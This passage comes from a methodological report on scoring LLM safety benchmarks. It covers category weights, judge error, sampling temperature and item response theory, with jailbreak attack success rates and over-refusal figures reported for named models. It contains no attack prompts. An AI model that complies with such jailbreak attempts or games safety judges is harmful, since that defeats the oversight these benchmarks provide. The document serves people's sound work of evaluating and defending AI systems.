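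Equal weights require no estimates of frequency or severity, and they give categories that list creators tend to neglect the same influence on the result as the others. Xie and colleagues argue that failures in those categories can be as serious as failures in the popular ones. They also designed their categories so that users can drop any they consider acceptable, since some developers want their models to give legal advice, for example.

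Equal weighting makes the result depend on where the category boundaries are drawn, because splitting a category in two doubles its weight. *GMP* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for content moderation, compared SORRY-Bench's categories and found that system intrusion and malware were the most similar pair. They share technical vocabulary and often describe steps in the same attack. Together they have 20 items, while self-harm has 10. The broader groupings are also uneven. Of the 44 categories, 15 concern potentially inappropriate topics and five concern unqualified advice, so the first group has three times the weight of the second.

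An evaluator who cannot justify one set of category weights can report the score under several. This takes little extra work, because changing the weights requires no new model responses.

### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose model A refuses 95% of cybercrime requests and 70% of misinformation requests, while model B refuses 80% and 90%. Their overall scores depend on the proportion of each type of request in the list.

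| Cybercrime / misinformation | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 90 | 82 | A |
| 57% / 43% | 84 | 84 | tie |
| 50% / 50% | 82.5 | 85 | B |
| 20% / 80% | 75 | 88 | B |

Neither model's behavior changes from row to row. To find the weight at which they tie, compare A's lead on cybercrime, which is 15 points, with B's lead on misinformation, which is 20. With *w* as the weight of cybercrime, the scores are equal when

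$$15w = 20(1 - w), \qquad w = \frac{20}{15 + 20} \approx 0.57$$

Model A leads if cybercrime has more than 57% of the weight, and B leads if it has less. On a list with HarmBench's 67 cybercrime and 65 misinformation items, B would lead by about two points.

Changing the mix can reverse the ranking only when each model leads in at least one category. If A refused more requests in both categories, it would rank first under every mix, although its lead would still vary in size.

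This reasoning assumes that the evaluator knows the category rates, but ten items per category are too few to establish them. Each item moves a category's refusal rate by ten points. If the items were a random sample, a model that refuses 74% of all the requests in a category would still refuse all ten about once in every 20 tests. Even with the large gap between A and B on cybercrime, B would tie with A or beat it about a quarter of the time if each were tested on ten items.

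Looking for a model's weakest category is riskier still, because the lowest score may be low by chance. If a model's true refusal rate is exactly 90% in every category, a list with JailbreakBench's layout has a 52% chance of showing a rate of 70% or lower in at least one category. With SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, the chance is 96%. A small, equal number of requests per category can support an overall average, but a claim that a model is weak on one topic needs many more requests on that topic.

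### Evidence that models differ by category

Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that, averaged over many models, attacks succeeded about equally often in every HarmBench category except copyright. Success rates for individual models varied much more across categories. Attacks on Llama 2 and the GPT models succeeded most often on misinformation, while attacks on Baichuan 2 and Starling succeeded most often on chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Those models are now outdated, but the result shows that an average over models can hide the kind of differences that can reverse a ranking when the mix of categories changes.

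Some of these differences are deliberate. Xie and colleagues found that most of the 56 models they tested readily gave legal advice, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every such request. GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult topics, which earlier OpenAI models had usually declined. This fits guidance OpenAI published in 2024 that permits such discussion. A list with many requests for professional advice would favor Gemini 1.5 Flash for its stricter policy, whether or not that policy prevents harm. Ten items are enough to detect differences this large, since chance would rarely produce ten refusals from one model and almost none from the others.

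JailbreakBench offers less direct evidence. Chao and colleagues compared attack success on the items they wrote, those from AdvBench, and those from HarmBench and the related competition. They ran four attacks on each of four models, and four of the 16 combinations failed on every item. In the other 12, their own items never had the highest success rate, and in eight they had the lowest. One automated attack on the model Vicuna succeeded on 58% of their own items, 83% of those from AdvBench and 81% of the rest.

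Chao and colleagues consider the rates fairly consistent and attribute the lower rates on new items mainly to the different mix of categories in each source. The new items could also be harder to attack regardless of topic. Comparing items from different sources within the same category would separate the two explanations, but ten items per category are too few for a useful comparison. The AdvBench group has only 18 items in total, so one item moves its rate by more than five points.

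More recent figures show how weighting can raise or lower a score. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, sent HarmBench's 400 text items to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. A language model then judged the responses under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. The table gives the average share of responses judged harmful.

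| HarmBench category | Items | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% |

The overall rate is 9.4% when every item counts equally and 7.1% when every category does, a quarter lower, mainly because copyright then counts for less. Someone comparing scores calculated in these two ways could mistake the difference for an improvement in safety. Zhang averaged the category rates over all six models, so the table cannot show whether the weighting would change how the models rank.

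### When the mix hardly matters

A model trained to be cautious may be cautious about every category of harm. If models that refuse more cybercrime requests also refuse more requests in every other category, any sensible mix will produce much the same ranking of models, and there will be little point in debating the weights.

Spagliardi and colleagues approximated AIR-Bench 2024's full ranking with six items. Six items cannot cover the benchmark's 314 risks, so much of what separates the models in that ranking must be common to many categories. However, their measure of success was a rank correlation of 0.90 on groups of ten models, which still allows models to change places. If first swapped with second, third with fourth, and so on through a group of ten, the correlation would still be 0.94.

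*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) sorted its own 14 categories into SORRY-Bench's four broad domains, such as hate speech and assistance with crime, and compared results from the two lists. Both lists ranked small models similarly within each domain, which suggests that scores for a broad domain do not depend heavily on who wrote the items. The comparison does not show whether a model that resists hate-speech requests also resists requests for help with crime, which is what matters for the mix of categories.

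The prevalence figures from WildChat allow a more direct test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* applies them to the AIR-Bench refusal rates of 20 models from 2023 and 2024 and states that this preserves model rankings. The weighting multiplies every model's failure rate in a category by the same number, so it cannot change the ranking within that category, but adding the categories together can change the overall ranking.

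Whether Claude 3 Opus or Llama 3 8B refuses more depends on how the harm categories are weighted. With equal weights on the four categories, Opus refuses 85% of requests and Llama 83%. When the categories are weighted by how common they are in real use, Opus falls to 71% and Llama to 80%. Opus is stricter on self-harm, hate and violence, but it refuses only 69% of requests for sexual content, the dominant category, compared with 80% for Llama.

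Across all 20 models, however, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.98. Only 10 of the 190 possible pairs change places, even though the weight of sexual content rises from 25% to 86%. The mix makes almost no difference when separating strict models from lax ones, but it does determine whether Opus or Llama ranks higher.

The wide range of models partly explains the stability. Their refusal rates across AIR-Bench run from 25% to 85%, and reweighting four categories is unlikely to close a gap that large. But when leading models have similar overall scores, a modest difference in one category can reverse their order. A high correlation among 20 very different models is therefore weak evidence about the two or three that a buyer is considering.

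To find out whether the mix of categories changes the ranking of current models, researchers would need each model's result on every item, with the items labeled by category and enough of them in each category to measure it well. They could randomly split each category's items into two halves and look for pairs of models in which each model leads in a different category. The pairs should have similar overall scores, because those are the pairs whose order a different mix can change. If the same leads appear in both halves, the differences are real and the mix matters. If they mostly disappear in the second half, they were due to chance, and a single ranking is enough. Researchers could then use a statistical model of the responses to estimate how strongly the categories correlate, which would indicate how far the result extends to other models.

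For an evaluator comparing only two models, a simpler option is to publish the category weight at which they tie. If readers know that model A leads only when cybercrime makes up more than 57% of the mix, they can decide whether that resembles their own situation.

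## Turning responses into scores

Two evaluators can run the same list on the same model, with the same category weights, and still report different scores. They may count attempts differently or use judges with different standards for what counts as a refusal. The model may also respond differently the second time, because most systems generate text partly at random.

### Rules for counting attempts

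Suppose a model complies with a certain request 1% of the time. An evaluator who collects one response will almost certainly record a refusal. Another evaluator, who collects 392 responses and records a failure if any of them complies, will almost certainly record a failure. If *p* is the probability that a single response complies, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one compliant response in *K* tries is

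$$P_K = 1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this comes to about 98%.

| Chance per response | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Averaging *p* over the items on a list gives the one-shot rate, and averaging *P_K* gives the at-least-one rate. Researchers call both the attack success rate.

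The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. The researchers who ran it reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a rival. They generated 392 responses to each item with their own method and judged the one that looked most compliant, but they judged only a single response for the rival. Their method may be better, but the comparison cannot show that, because the extra tries alone could produce a large gap.

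Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests, drawing 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the at-least-one rate rose substantially under some of them. The settings affected how compliance was spread across the requests more than they affected average compliance.

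An extreme case shows why the spread of compliance across items matters. Suppose model A always complies with 20 of 100 items and never with the rest, while model B complies with every item 20% of the time. Both have a one-shot rate of 20%, but over ten tries model A's at-least-one rate is still 20% and model B's is 89%. Converting a published one-shot rate into an at-least-one rate therefore requires the results for each item.

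The one-shot rate suits a claim about how often people who send such requests once will get harmful help, while the at-least-one rate suits a claim about someone who keeps trying. For the at-least-one rate, *K* should be the number of tries that the conditions in the domain definition allow. An evaluator who wants to show that an attack method works should compare it with sending the plain request the same number of times.

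Extra responses do not have to change the quantity being estimated. HarmBench's formula averages the judge's decisions over all the test cases for an item, so more responses make the estimate steadier without pushing it up. A report should write out its scoring rule, because studies can use the same label for different rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for success by any of several attacks on an item, while another used it for the success rate of the single best attack.

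### How judge errors distort a rate

A judge can mark a response as compliant correctly or by mistake. Let α be the true rate of compliance. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of compliant responses that the judge marks as compliant, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it also marks as compliant. Compliant responses make up α of the total and contribute TPR · α to the measured rate. Safe responses make up the other 1 − α and contribute FPR · (1 − α). On average, then,

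$$E(\text{measured rate}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still favor one of them. Suppose both models comply half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly.

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
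| Model B | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

Model A appears 14 points less safe, although the two behave equally well.

False positives distort the measured compliance rate most when compliance is rare, as it is for many current models on blunt requests. If a model complies 1% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the measured rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the responses marked as compliant are safe. If a developer then halved the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only to 5.4%.

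Error rates differ between models in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of attacks in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge built on ChatGPT, which reverses the order.

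Overall accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of responses to attacks. One set has 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and human labelers counted 73 as successful attacks. A judge using JailbreakBench's instructions was 85.5% accurate on this set, but a judge that never marked a response as a successful attack would have been 78% accurate. The human labelers agreed with only 64.7% of the JailbreakBench judge's "successful attack" labels.

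Those figures imply that the judge correctly identified 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly marked 30 other responses as successes. Its labels would therefore give a success rate of 26%, compared with the 22% that people found. The two kinds of error partly cancel here, but they would not cancel in the same way for a model that complied less often.

The most accurate of the six, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It was 95.2% accurate on this set and wrongly marked 3.9% of the unsuccessful responses as successful. It also came first on the other set, but its creators had assembled that one. Mu used the same general-purpose language model for every judge that needs one, so the differences among those judges come from their procedures. The figures for JailbreakBench's judge may therefore not hold for the model its creators originally used. Mu doesn't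 report how closely the people who labeled the 330 responses agreed, so some apparent errors may be responses that reasonable readers would label differently.

### Where judges disagree

Most evaluators write their instructions to the judge once and never test another wording. Zhang, whose HarmBench results by category appeared above, wrote 12 versions. Each version either told the judge to break the response into separate claims or asked for one overall verdict, and either gave the judge the role of an expert or used neutral language. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations and used the same definition of harm in all 12. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same stored responses with every version.

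The measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points, while the rate for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 points. Rewording within a single combination accounted for most of the variation, shifting DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points.

The models' rankings varied less across wordings than their rates did. Zhang measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average over all pairs of wordings was 0.89, so two wordings typically disagreed about the order of roughly one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 always came last and MiniMax M2 nearly always came first. The reversals were in the middle of the table, where GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places depending on the wording. A buyer choosing between those two would learn little from results from one set of instructions.

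The measured rate for copyright requests, averaged over the six models, moved by 39.6 points between the judge's wordings, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright items make up a quarter of the list, so they alone could shift the overall average by about ten points. On the other 300 items, the average could shift by at most 3.5 points. The judge's wording therefore matters much less, on average, for a domain that excludes copyright. Without human labels, the experiment cannot show which wording was most accurate. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also scoring its own responses along with those of competing models.

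Judges can agree much more closely on over-refusal than on harmful compliance. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judges from different developers label responses from 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The correlation between the two judges' rates for the models was 0.990 for over-refusal and 0.356 for harmful compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of hateful prompts, one judge found harmful compliance in 0.11% of cases and the other in 1.12%.

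The judges disagreed mostly on responses that included a disclaimer, helped indirectly or began with a safety warning. A judge can usually tell whether a model has declined to answer a harmless question, but when a model gives a hedged answer to a harmful one, the judge must decide how much help is too much. The low correlation may exaggerate the problem, because many of the models had compliance rates close to zero, leaving little variation to correlate. Al Hasan and Biswas also had one person review 50 cases in which the judges disagreed. The reviewer reportedly sided with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. Those totals cannot both be right if the judges gave different labels each time, so the review does not show which judge to trust.

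**Ambiguous responses.** Some judges, like AIR-Bench's, give ambiguous responses a middle score of 0.5. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) used such a scale to test 26 models with up to 4 billion parameters. For 16 of these models, a GPT-4o judge labeled 55% of responses to HarmBench as ambiguous, compared with 6% of responses to SimpleSafetyTests, whose requests are shorter and simpler.

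Many of these responses were garbled or off topic. A model that produces nonsense when asked for help with a crime has done no harm, but it hasn't refused either. Counting 0.5 as safe gives the model credit for incompetence, while counting it as harmful overstates the danger it poses. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings under several treatments, including dropping the ambiguous cases. A model's rank among the 16 varied by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench but by less than one on SimpleSafetyTests.

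However, judges can disagree even when they label few responses ambiguous. When Shaik and colleagues compared the GPT-4o judge with a Llama judge, one judge chose "safe" and the other "harmful" on 11% of the SimpleSafetyTests responses but only 4% of the HarmBench ones.

The same decision can change how much worse one model looks than another. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, collected 100 responses to each of 90 AIR-Bench requests and calculated failure rates under three definitions. The table compares Google's Gemma 3N E4B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

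| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful responses and other non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse under every definition, but readers could make quite different decisions depending on whether it is eleven times worse or two and a half times worse. Shaik and colleagues recommend reporting the share of ambiguous responses alongside the score. They also propose multiplying the score by the share of responses that received a clear label, but that combines the score and the ambiguity in a single number again. Publishing the three shares separately is simpler and lets readers apply their own definition.

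### Random variation in the responses

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely next token. Higher temperatures give less likely tokens a greater chance of being picked. Many evaluators use a temperature of 0 and collect one response per item, assuming that a repeat run would give the same result.

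Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests had responses with different labels.

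For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label for its request 92.5% of the time when all temperatures were pooled. At a fixed temperature of 0, a single response matched the majority of five in 98.7% of cases, and at a temperature of 1 it did so in 90.3%. Most lists use a fixed temperature, so for an evaluator who works at 0, the pooled figure overstates how often a single response differs from the majority. The majority vote always includes the response being tested, so agreement is somewhat higher than it would be against fresh responses.

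The three-way labels also account for part of the instability. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal instead. Copyright requests were again the least stable by far.

A temperature of 0 does not make the text fully repeatable, because small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change a word. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen used the identical responses to separate the judge's inconsistency from the model's. Among requests with five identical responses, the judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

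The average of single responses is an unbiased estimate of the one-shot refusal rate. Some responses look safer than the model's usual behavior and others look worse, so the errors partly cancel, and a mismatch of 7.5% does not make the refusal rate wrong by 7.5 points. Majority labels can introduce bias, because if a model complies with an item 40% of the time, the majority label is "safe" and the score leaves out those failures.

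For a fixed list of *M* items with *n* independent responses to each, the standard error of the one-shot rate, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}$$

Items that the model always refuses or never refuses add nothing to the standard error from sampling responses. If a model always refuses 80 of 100 items and refuses the other 20 half the time, this standard error is 2.2 points with one response per item and 1.0 with five. Sampling more responses per item doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of items.

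**Rates for individual requests.** Claims about particular requests need many more responses. Broadwater found that estimated failure rates settled after roughly 20 to 50 responses per request. The four models in that experiment had average safety scores from 0.77 to 0.99 with three responses per request. With 100 responses per request, every model had fewer requests with no failures, partly because each request had more chances to fail. Higher temperatures did not always raise the failure rate. GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% at a temperature of 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

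Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimated a refusal probability for each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Their method starts from a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the evaluator believes before seeing any responses. Theirs leans toward items that the model nearly always or nearly never refuses. If the model then refuses an item *r* times in *n* tries, the updated distribution for its refusal probability θ is

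$$\theta \mid r, n \sim \mathrm{Beta}(0.5 + r,\; 0.5 + n - r)$$

The Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and narrows as responses accumulate. After one refusal in one try, it gives a 28% probability that the model refuses the item more than 95% of the time. That probability rises to 69% after ten refusals in a row and reaches 95% after 38.

Combining the 100 distributions gives information that an average doesn't. Kher and colleagues estimated how many of the items GPT-4o-mini refuses more than 95% of the time, and this was almost certainly fewer than it refused in a single run at a temperature of 0. They also estimated a 90% probability that the model refused at least one item less than 2% of the time. A single run would have recorded one failure on that item without showing that the model almost always fails on it. They had added an instruction encouraging compliance to every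 request, so these results do not describe how the model handles the requests without it.

They also tried to collect fewer responses by choosing, after each one, the item whose next response should reduce the uncertainty most. On JailbreakBench, this gave almost no advantage in finding which items exceed 95%, because most items behaved alike and all needed many responses to confirm. With a threshold of 80% or lower, the method needed 54% to 84% fewer responses than cycling through the list.

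### A scoring protocol

An evaluator should begin with a pilot on a few dozen items from every category, collecting about five responses to each at the temperature users will encounter. The pilot shows how often responses change, how many are ambiguous, and whether two or three wordings of the judge's instructions give different results. The evaluator should then decide on the counting rule, the treatment of ambiguous responses and the judge's exact wording before the main run, because choosing them afterwards would allow the same kind of favoritism as choosing category weights afterwards.

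After the main run, people check a sample of each model's responses without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. At least two people should label each response and report how often they agreed. Pooling the models for this check would hide differences in judge error between models, which distort comparisons. If the evaluation includes attacks, people should also check each class of attack separately, because some attacks produce confused responses that judges mistake for compliance.

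When the model rarely complies, a random sample for human review would contain few compliant responses, so it is better to sample the responses the judge marked as compliant separately from the rest. Suppose a judge marks 60 of a model's 400 responses as compliant. People review all 60 and confirm 42. They also review 100 of the other 340 and find 3 compliant ones, which suggests about 10 among all 340. The corrected total is about 52, a rate of 13%, compared with the judge's 15%.

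Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the responses the judge passed. After finding 3 in 100, the true share could still be from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the corrected rate could be between roughly 11% and 18%. Reviewing more of the passed responses would narrow that range.

If the evaluator already knows the judge's error rates for this model from an earlier check, rearranging the equation for the measured rate gives the correction directly:

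$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

For the two models in the table of judge errors, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, both equal to the true rate of 0.50. Dividing by 0.60 also makes the standard error 1.7 times as large, even before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates. If a judge's TPR is close to its FPR, the correction magnifies chance error too much to be worthwhile. Error rates measured on one model also can't be used to correct another model's score, because the judge's error rates differ between models.

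The number of responses to collect per item depends on the claim. For an average one-shot rate, the evaluator can put the pilot's responses into the standard error formula to see whether one response per item is enough or whether three or five would noticeably reduce the error. An at-least-one rate needs at least *K* responses per item, unless the evaluator is willing to rely on the formula that assumes independent tries. A claim about the worst item, or about every item exceeding some threshold, needs dozens of responses per item.

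The evaluator should keep every response and verdict, along with the settings that produced them. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the records from earlier work were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates under a different rule.

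## Estimating how difficult and informative each request is

Within a category, the refusal rate usually counts every request equally. A request that every model declines adds as much to a score as one that only the most careful models decline, although only the second helps to tell models apart. To find the requests that separate models, researchers record the judge's verdicts in a response table, with a row for each model and a column for each request. In this invented example, 1 is a safe response and 0 an unsafe one.

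| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Items 3 and 4 look equally hard, since two of the five models pass each. But the two models that pass item 3 also pass items 1 and 2 and fail item 4. Passing item 3 therefore suggests that a model is safer, while passing item 4 suggests, if anything, that it is less safe. Item response theory (IRT) uses the whole table at once to estimate how hard each item is and how well it separates safer models from less safe ones.

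### From responses to abilities

The simplest version is the Rasch model:

$$P = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

*P* is the probability of a safe response, θ is the language model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. Ability here means only a tendency to give responses that the judge marks as safe. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of giving a safe response. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

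Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, explains why many psychometricians favor the Rasch model. When two language models face the same item, the ratio of their odds of passing depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the item's difficulty cancels out. Evaluators can therefore compare models that faced different items from the same calibrated list, as long as the Rasch model fits the data. The number of items passed also contains all the information about ability in the responses, so a plain refusal rate loses none of it. However, the scale has no natural zero, so a model with an ability of 2 is not twice as safe as one with an ability of 1.

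The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, adds a discrimination *a* for each item:

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Discrimination (*a*) controls how steeply the chance of passing rises around the item's difficulty. A model whose ability is one unit below the difficulty has a 12% chance of passing an item with *a* = 2 and a 38% chance with *a* = 0.5. One unit above, the chances are 88% and 62%. The 2PL weights each item by its discrimination when estimating ability, so the first item counts four times as much as the second. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore get different ability estimates if they failed different items.

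The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor, the chance that even the least safe model passes. In a multiple-choice exam, the floor comes from guessing. On a refusal list, it could come from a judge that passes some harmful responses, or from weak models whose nonsense the judge counts as safe. The four-parameter model (4PL) also adds a ceiling below 100%, for items that even the safest models sometimes fail.

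As researchers normally use them, these statistical models all assume that the more able of two language models is at least as likely to pass each item. A language model that is strict about weapons and lax about fraud can break that assumption. Evaluators can test the assumption more directly than people who give exams to humans can, because they can send a language model the same request many times and estimate its probability of passing from the responses.

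Software fits the model by finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together make the observed table most probable. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the analyst has to fix the scale, often by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The calculation multiplies the probabilities for separate items, which is correct only if the responses are independent once ability is taken into account. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that two items may both depend on some further factor that ability leaves out, even if the model sees each request in a fresh conversation and has no memory of the others. For example, a model that fails one wording of a request will probably fail another, whatever its general ability.

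### Information and standard error

An item provides the most information about a model when the outcome is hardest to predict. For the 2PL, the information from one item at ability θ, and the standard error of an ability estimated from the whole list, are

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1 - P), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum I(\theta)}}$$

The table gives the information from the sharp and blunt items when both have a difficulty of 0.

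| Ability | Sharp item (*a* = 2) | Blunt item (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.037 |

At an ability of 0, one sharp item provides as much information as 16 blunt ones. The blunt item never provides more than 0.0625, so no choice of models would make it as informative as the sharp item is at its best. But the sharp item's advantage disappears quickly as ability rises. The two are nearly equal at an ability of 2, and the blunt item provides more at 3, because a model with that ability is almost certain to pass the sharp one.

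A list of 25 sharp items would give a standard error of 0.20 for a model with an ability of 0 and 0.75 for a model with an ability of 2. Such a list can therefore measure an average model well but a very safe one badly, and a single margin of error for the whole list would hide this difference.

The formula also shows how much near-duplicates overstate precision. If the 25 items were five requests in five wordings each, and a model always responded the same way to every wording of a request, the list would contain five items' worth of information and the true standard error at 0 would be 0.45. AdvBench has 58 distinct behaviors. In the worst case, where models never distinguish between versions of the same behavior, the formula would give a standard error about a third of its proper size.

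### Calibrating the published lists

Two studies from 2026 fitted these models to commonly used lists. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks. Five, including AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, test whether models refuse harmful requests. The other three cover over-refusal, health requests whose harm depends on context, and truthfulness. The team collected one response per item at a temperature of 0 and scored it with that benchmark's prescribed judge. They dropped items that lacked valid scores or on which every model had the same result, leaving 5,067 items.

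Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the 2PL to six benchmarks, using 29 to 82 models for each. For four of them, including HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AIR-Bench 2024, they used the responses that HELM Safety publishes and counted a response as safe only if it received the judge's highest safety rating. The other two are multiple-choice tests, which they ran themselves on 29 models.

On every benchmark, the rankings by ability and by raw score correlated at 0.97 or higher. This supports the 2PL less than it seems to, because both rankings come from the same responses. Under the Rasch model they would match exactly, even if it fit the data poorly. The result does suggest that someone who has already run a full list and only wants to rank the models will gain little from IRT. IRT is more useful for studying the items.

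Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether all items could be assumed to have equal discrimination. They rejected this assumption on all eight benchmarks using a likelihood-ratio test, which measures whether letting discrimination vary between items improves the fit by more than chance would. The estimated discriminations within each benchmark varied roughly tenfold.

However, two common criteria for choosing between statistical models gave different results. Both weigh fit against a penalty for each parameter, which is 2 points for AIC and about 5 for BIC with a group of this size. The 2PL had the better AIC on all eight benchmarks, but the model with equal discrimination had the better BIC on seven. The published differences imply that separate discriminations improve the fit on HarmBench by about 1,200 points, while the penalty for them is roughly 590 points under AIC and 1,510 under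 BIC. The items almost certainly differ in discrimination, but the BIC results are a reason to be cautious about estimating hundreds of separate discriminations from about 170 models.

A result from Stewart and colleagues seems to favor the Rasch model more strongly, but the software probably fitted their 2PL badly. They hid a fifth of 81 models' HarmBench responses and predicted them from the rest. The log-loss, an error measure that penalizes confident wrong predictions most, was 0.330 for the Rasch model and 0.470 for the one-dimensional 2PL. A 2PL with all its discriminations set to 1 is a Rasch model, so the best possible 2PL cannot fit the visible responses worse. Yet theirs fit them far worse, with an AIC of 25,806 against the Rasch model's 17,158, and AIC's penalty for the 2PL's 398 extra parameters explains only 796 points of that gap. If the software did settle on poor parameter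 values, the comparison is little evidence of whether the items differ in discrimination. Their one-dimensional 3PL, which is more flexible still, reached a log-loss of 0.322.

**Unstable discriminations.** If every tested model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the item's best-fitting discrimination is infinite. This often happens by chance when few models are tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added priors, which make extreme values less plausible unless the data strongly support them.

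To check that the priors helped, they split the language models into two random halves and fitted the 2PL to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of it remained in the second. Without priors, AdvBench's top 25 kept 28% of their discrimination and HarmBench's kept 38%. With priors, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. Some loss is inevitable because chance inflates some of the highest estimates. Even with priors, a developer who chooses AdvBench items for their high discrimination can expect to lose about a third of it when testing other models.

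This affects how to read the spread that Spagliardi and colleagues report. They divided the standard deviation of each benchmark's item discriminations by the mean and got 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests, 0.61 for HarmBench, 0.92 for AIR-Bench 2024 and 0.97 for a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. A high figure suggests that a few items account for most of a benchmark's ability to separate models, which makes very short tests possible. But estimation error also widens the spread, so some of the items that appear most discriminating are probably ordinary.

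### Models near the ceiling

Three of the sets in HELM Safety are close to saturated. Stewart and colleagues found that the models' average pass rates are between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team (a collection of adversarial conversations) and the harmful half of XSTest, a set built to study over-refusal. With 81 models and a pass rate of 0.93, only about six models fail a typical item. The average pass rate on HarmBench is 0.67.

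The table illustrates the drawback with two lists of 100 invented items, all with a discrimination of 1. The easy list's items have a difficulty of −2.6, so a model with an ability of 0 passes 93% of them. The harder list's items have a difficulty of −0.7, and the same model passes 67%.

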